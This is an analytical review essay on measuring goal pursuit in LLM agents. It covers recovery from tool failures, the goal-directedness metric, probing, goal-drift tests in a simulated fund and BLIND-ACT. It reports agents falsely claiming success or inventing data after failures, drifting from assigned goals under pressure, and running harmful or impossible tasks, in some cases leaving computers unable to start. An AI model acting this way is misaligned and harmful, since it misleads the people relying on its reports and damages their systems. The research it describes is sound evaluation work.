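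Ao and colleagues also report that the more advanced models coped with errors in order and parameters but were vulnerable to "semantic drift", which presumably means steps that stray from the task. An agent that follows such steps may still be pursuing the user's goal. A user who asks for a sales report but lists steps for a stock report has given conflicting evidence of what they want, and the steps are more specific than the request. A fairer test would state the purpose plainly ("I need the true total for the tax return"), include one wrong step, and score only the total.

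### Instructions to keep going

Developers sometimes describe rerouting in terms of goals. *Agency is the New Resilience*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, says that agents use whatever they have access to "toward their assigned goal", looking elsewhere if data is missing and trying another tool if one doesn't work. Agents may well often do this, but the description doesn't show whether the behavior comes from a disposition of the model or from an instruction in its prompt. Kraishan's prompt contained such an instruction in every trial, and the rerun of those tasks kept it, so neither experiment measured its effect.

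An instruction to keep going contains no information about the fault, so it can raise both rates without changing the difference *D*. If it raised repeats after transient errors from 40% to 80%, and calls after unrecoverable errors from 10% to 50%, *D* would stay at 30 points. The recovery rate on transient faults would double, but the agent would be no better at matching its actions to its situation. Advice that describes the fault, like most of the guidance sentences above, can raise *D*. ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt combines this kind of advice with instructions to keep going.

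Pressure to continue has a downside when access is refused. The coding agent that sent an average of 7.7 requests to a service that would never accept one was very persistent by that count, but in a third of its runs it then invented the data.

### Training agents to recover

A prompt affects one run, whereas training changes the model wherever it runs. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained four open models on more than 50,000 records of agents using tools. About 80% of the records contain a failure followed by a recovery, and the rest are ordinary successes. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, working from a dictionary of over 55 failures and recommended responses. After a timeout, for instance, the agent should wait and retry, and after a "not found" error it should check the address and then try another tool. The training gives extra weight to the text of the recovery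 steps:

*L* = *L*(whole record) + *λ* × *L*(recovery steps)

where each *L* measures how badly the model predicts the text, and *λ* sets the extra weight.

The method combines training with a lookup at run time. When a tool fails, the system finds the most similar failure in its dictionary and carries out the response listed there. The paper also reports results without this lookup, which show how much the trained model contributes on its own.

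| Model | Recovery rate, untrained | Trained, no lookup | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Kraishan quotes the rise from 23.75% to 89.86% in the first row. (The paper's abstract gives both 89.86% and 89.68%, and its results table gives 89.68%.) For Gemma, training accounts for about 38 points of the gain and the lookup for another 28. A rival method without that training, in which a critic chose from a list of prepared recovery actions, reached 76.3% with the same model. So providing prepared responses helped at least as much as training.

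As in ToolMaze, "recovery" here includes some appropriate stops, because the dictionary's prescribed response to denied access is to stop and report. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the runs, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. The score therefore partly measures how closely the models imitate the responses they learned from GPT-5. By the same grading, false claims of success became rarer, falling from 71% to 17% of failures for Gemma.

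It is less clear how well the training carries over to new failures. Vuddanti and colleagues built a separate test with errors that are not in the dictionary and report recovery rates above 79% on it. But the individual figures for that test match those in the main table after rounding, so it is difficult to tell how much the unfamiliar errors reduced recovery. A clearer result is that models trained on failures without the written recoveries fell back on retrying once and missed the points where they should have changed plan or tool. Models learned to make those changes from the written recoveries.

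### Whether a trained disposition is less of a goal

Training a model to recover from errors doesn't settle whether its disposition to recover is a goal. Natural selection and practice gave Tugby's falcon its way of following prey, and a nurse who responds to a cardiac arrest exactly as she learned to in drills still wants the patient to live. In one respect, a trained disposition is a better candidate for a goal than a prompted one, because it belongs to the model and should appear in scaffolds that its trainers never saw. This doesn't apply to PALADIN's lookup, which is part of the scaffold.

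A nurse drilled in a standard treatment does something else if that treatment would harm the patient. An agent's trained responses are more like a goal to the extent that it drops them when they stop serving their purpose. A benchmark that grades agents on giving the trained response can't detect this.

Timeouts are a good test of whether an agent's recovery is more than habit. PALADIN's dictionary recommends a retry, and the guidance in *Same Error, Different Recovery* tells models that a retry should succeed, although the paper adds that this guidance should apply only where repeating a call is safe. Repeating a query about last month's sales is safe, but repeating a bank transfer whose confirmation went missing is not, because the first transfer may have gone through. An agent trained on thousands of retries, with no examples of checking first, would show something more than habit if it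 read the account's transactions before sending the transfer again.

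## Experiments designed to measure goal pursuit

Tool-failure benchmarks mainly measure how reliable agents are, and any evidence they provide about goals is a by-product. Other researchers have tried to measure goal pursuit directly by comparing what a model does with what it can do, examining its internal signals, pushing it towards a competing goal, and giving it tasks it should abandon. How to interpret their results depends partly on what counts as having a goal, which philosophers and scientists have long disputed.

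### Three accounts of having a goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that purpose is a form of negative feedback, in which a system registers how far it is from its goal and acts to reduce the difference. A homing torpedo works this way. Nagel's idea of persistence is closely related.

A retry loop has a goal by this standard, since it detects an error and acts until the error is gone. But it checks only whether the call succeeded, so it will stop even if the call returns half the rows. An agent that opens a backup file, sees that it covers the wrong month and keeps looking is trying to reduce the difference between the total it has and the total the user asked for. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies the science of feedback to agents, describes some agents that do less than the retry loop. They receive an error code and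 go on to their next planned command without any diagnosis.

Israel Scheffler objected to the feedback account of goal pursuit with the example of a cat at an empty mousehole. The cat may be hunting a mouse even though there is no mouse to send it a signal. An agent can likewise search for a backup that nobody made. The usual reply is that the system compares its situation with a stored standard, as a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps heating a room that will never get that warm. This answers the objection, but it requires the system to contain a representation of the goal.

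According to the summary of the debate in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026), some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, hold that a system has a goal only if it represents that goal internally. A retry loop contains a counter and a test for errors but nothing that represents sales, so on this view it has no goal concerning the sales total. Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent that reroutes has such a goal. Its prompt contains the words "sales total", but a representation isn't enough, since a shopping list represents groceries without having any goal. The agent must have an internal representation of the total that also steers what it does.

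Daniel Dennett's best-known objection concerns a chess program that the designer of a rival program criticised for thinking it should get its queen out early. This described the program's play well, although no part of the program contained that aim. A search for a representation could therefore miss a goal that arises from many small processes. Defenders can reply that a representation may still exist when it is spread over many parts. They can add that an agent's internal workings matter when two agents have behaved alike so far but would behave differently later, like the agent that wants the true total and the one that wants an answer that looks finished.

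Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal predicts its behaviour well. The retry loop's behaviour is fully predicted by "it repeats the call up to three times". Ascribing a desire for the true total to the loop adds a false prediction, that it will try the backup. Ascribing that desire to an agent that reroutes is useful because it predicts that the agent will look for other records, check the month and stop once it has the figure. It is much less useful for Llama-3.3-70B, which stopped after 2% or 100% of refusals depending on how the conversation was arranged.

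The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. Treating it as an intelligent speaker would predict its replies very well, although it only looks them up. Babu and Agrawal's table of recovery rules is a tiny version of this machine. One reply is that nobody could build the complete table, and that the predictions fail at the first fault a real table omits. On Dennett's view, then, the most useful evidence comes from faults that nobody prepared the agent for.

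### Separating ability from effort

All three accounts allow an agent to have a goal and fall short of it through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the agent's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the average score of an agent that acts at random, and *R*\* is the best average score that the agent's abilities would allow. The researchers estimate *R*\* by testing those abilities separately. A GD of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A value above 1 suggests that the researchers underestimated the agent's abilities.

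Suppose two agents have to report the monthly sales total while the database is permanently locked. Each must find the backup file, pick out the right rows and add them up. Researchers first test these steps one at a time, then lock the database.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the file when that is the whole task | 60% | 100% |
| Picks out the right rows | 50% | 95% |
| Adds them up correctly | 90% | 95% |
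| Predicted recovery rate | 27% | 90% |
| Actual recovery rate | 25% | 45% |
| GD | 0.93 | 0.50 |

If the steps are independent, the predicted recovery rate is the product of their success rates, which for Agent A is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27%. An agent making random calls would almost never report the right total, so *R*₀ is zero and GD is the actual rate divided by the predicted one. Agent A recovers in a quarter of its runs, which is close to its predicted rate. Agent B recovers almost twice as often, but at only half its predicted rate. Ranking the two by recovery rate would therefore put them in the wrong order if the aim is to measure how hard they pursue the goal.

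Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and earlier on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the agent has three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Its measurements are off by about 10%, but it can repeat them to improve its estimate. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated a single block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the height of its towers as *R*\*.

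No model clearly reached a GD of 1 on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

Two of the tests resemble fault injection. In one, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the agent sometimes received an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD scores, so their failures came mostly from limited ability. In the other, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Among the non-Gemini models, those with higher GD scores built more after the collapse. The models ranked in roughly the same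 order across all the main tasks, which is some evidence that GD reflects a lasting property of a model. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged the agent changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The measure depends on how the researchers divide up the task. If they tell Agent B to find a backup file in the separate test, they supply the idea of using one. An agent that never thought of the backup in the full task would then get a low GD because it planned poorly. Everitt and colleagues recognise this problem. They found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although on three of the four main tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. A model might also put little effort into the separate tests, which would make *R*\* too low and GD too high.

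GD does not test whether a system has a goal. A retry loop scores 1 because it can only repeat a call and does so every time. But GD can help show when an agent recovers rarely because it lacks the ability, in which case rare recovery is a bad reason to deny that it has a goal. This matters for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, since *Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that current ones lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own, and a recovery rate alone cannot separate the two.

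### Comparing an agent's moves with the best route

In a simple enough world, researchers can work out the best action at every step and don't need separate tests of ability. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, ranging from no inner walls to a full maze. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. It attempted 300 grids ten times each.

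The agent's moves were on a shortest route 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves in mazes were optimal. This steady decline with difficulty looks more like limited ability than a goal that comes and goes.

The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty but require different moves, so a model that had only learned to head for one corner would do badly. The researchers found no significant difference in any of their measures. In Nagel's terms, the agent reached the goal from different starting points.

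Three further grids tested more than one goal. When the goal was behind a locked door, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A benchmark that used only the locked door would have missed this habit, because the agent needed the key to reach the goal.

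### Reading beliefs and plans from inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the agent's representation of the grid in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from these numbers what each square contained. On 11-by-11 grids, the probe got 75.7% of squares right. It located the agent and the goal only roughly, usually to within two squares.

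The researchers used this decoded map to check whether the agent's wrong moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Probing adds evidence that behaviour alone doesn't provide, because an agent heading for the wrong square may still be pursuing the goal with a false belief about where it is, just as an agent may add up half the rows believing it has them all.

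The figure needs a comparison with chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open space, and some errors would also count as optimal moves on a random map. Overall, the decoded map predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, averaging about 83% compared with 87%. The map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

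Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model's reasoning, it predicted the first five moves all correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. These results are some evidence of a plan, though a probe that had learned that agents often keep going in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

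These results don't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. The grid is in the prompt, so the activations are bound to contain some record of it, and a probe could presumably find the useless key as well. Finding an object's location in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model is aiming for it. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered all its layers at once, at the grid itself or just before the answer.

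Sen Sharma and colleagues produced stronger causal evidence with a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They gave it lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encoded the next task. When they copied this output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model began to program the copied task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. A language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches. Copying the same internal signal thus caused the model to work toward the same end by different steps. This comes close to what the representation account requires, at least for goals as small as writing one line of code.

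The 122 heads were enough to pass on the information in the instructions when the researchers hid the instructions from nearly all the other heads in the upper layers. But blocking only those 122 did little harm, so the model has other ways of passing on the same information.

Sen Sharma and colleagues report in a footnote that models of this size do not robustly keep to a goal when they meet an unexpected obstacle. This matters for the argument from recovery because it means a model can represent a goal internally and still fail to persist with it. If that is right, a poor recovery rate doesn't show that the representation is missing, and researchers who find one can't infer from it how the agent will behave when a tool breaks.

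They also propose that the model rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with the progress so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from word to word. A goal maintained this way could be fragile if the conversation fills up with signs of a different goal.

### Pressing an agent towards another goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested that kind of fragility on models that are now old. Their agent managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and stakeholder emails that put pressure on it to care about profit, but none directly ordered it to change its goal. The researchers called any move away from the original goal "goal drift" and measured it by comparing the proportion of the budget the agent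 put into suitable shares with and without pressure. If pressure reduced that proportion from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its main goal and then return to cutting emissions. Here the researchers also scored how many unsuitable shares it failed to sell.

| Model | Drift from a profit goal under pressure, plain prompt | Return to the main goal after a temporary one |
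|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | Bought suitable shares in all 240 runs, but sometimes failed to sell a few old ones |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Bought suitable shares but kept more and more of the old ones |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Drifted substantially after only 16 steps |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst on the first test and the best on the second. The prompt probably explains much of this difference, because the agent in the second test was always told that it had only one goal and should ignore the rival one. Adding that instruction to the first test greatly reduced drift in every model. Without it, an agent whose stakeholders say they want a greener fund might reasonably conclude that its employer has changed its mind. Some of the behavior scored as drift could then be an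 attempt to do what the user wants.

The researchers looked for the cause of drift after the temporary phase. Replacing that phase with meaningless filler of the same length greatly reduced drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. They think the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, though they consider the evidence only suggestive. They also found the simulation too simple for strong models and advised against using it to compare future ones.

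In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made the prompt more explicit and changed the score to reflect the agent's current investments, so an agent that corrected itself could return to zero. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps with hardly any drift. The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of how easily pressure moves an agent.

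The newer models did worse when they had to continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. This test resembles recovery from a fault, but the disturbance is a record of what appear to be the agent's own mistakes, and no error message marks it.

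Unclear wording explained part of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered completely only when the prompt stated that the whole budget included shares the fund already held. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to treat the most serious cases first. Most models resisted the pressure there too, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes much more often than in the trading simulation.

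Many people would want an agent to abandon its assigned goal in that emergency room. Models acquire values in training that can conflict with the prompt, and a drift score counts it as a failure when a model acts on those values instead. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but kept following instructions that favoured them. The same agent can therefore look persistent or inconsistent depending on which goal the experimenter assigns.

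#### Telling drift from adaptation

A change of course may also be a sensible response to new information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no standard criterion for distinguishing such a change from drift. They can score adherence to the plan and to the goal separately, as in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where agents spend hours building video games. On large projects, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, while judges rated all of it as still serving the task. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent had made its plan, so scoring only adherence to the plan would have misclassified this work as drift.

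These long runs suggest that recent agents seldom forget what they are building, but they may still fail to finish. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until an outside check had confirmed a set number of valid items. In one type of task, agents with standard control software never finished, while software that kept a list of the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. As with retries, some of what looks like an agent's persistence can come from its control software.

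### Tasks that an agent should abandon

Sticking to a goal can also be a mistake. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which people switch targets when a better one comes along. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched targets in only 10 of 40 runs, and never more than once in a run.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied more harmful cases. They use "blind goal-directedness" to mean a tendency to pursue a user's request regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In 30 of them, the context makes an otherwise harmless request harmful. Another 30 leave out information that the agent ought to ask for or look up, and the remaining 30 are contradictory or impossible.

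One impossible task is to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of swap space, which a computer uses as extra memory, on a 54-gigabyte disk. When the graphical tool did not allow this, some agents switched to terminal commands, which sometimes damaged the disk's records so badly that the computer could no longer start. This behaviour fits James's pattern of a fixed end and varying means. A tool-failure benchmark that rewarded rerouting would have given the agents credit for switching to the terminal.

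A language model judged whether each agent showed an intention to go ahead blindly and whether it carried the intention out. The table gives results for five of the nine models and the average for all nine.

| Model | Went ahead blindly, all tasks | Carried it out, all tasks | Went ahead blindly, contradictory or impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 80.0% |
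| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 96.6% |
| Average of nine | 80.8% | 41.3% | 87.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B did relatively little damage, mostly because it was bad at using the computer. This case is the reverse of Agent A's low recovery rate, because here a lack of ability makes an agent look prudent.

These rates do not estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The judge's labels matched human labels in 93.75% of a sample, but the sample came only from GPT-4.1.

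The agents also may not have been pursuing the user's goal at all. One request was to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. An agent with that goal would refuse or suggest something safer. An agent that changes the permissions follows the stated method but defeats its purpose, much as Gemini did with the flawed plans in ResiliBench. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure, named a better one and applied the insecure one anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 called the swap request unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked for it. "Blind instruction-following" would describe such runs at least as well as "blind goal-directedness".

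Prompting agents to consider safety and feasibility, and to pause and reflect before each step, reduced the blind behaviour from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. So these agents could often recognise a bad task when asked to look for one. The prompt might also make them give up on difficult but reasonable tasks, but the benchmark cannot detect this because it contains only bad tasks.

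Pairing each bad task with a good one would fix this. An agent could receive a request for 20,000 gigabytes on one computer and 2 gigabytes on another, with the graphical tool broken on both. An agent that always tries another method would damage the first computer, and one that always stops would leave the second task undone. An agent that understood what the user needed should tell the user that the first request is impossible and try the terminal on the second computer.
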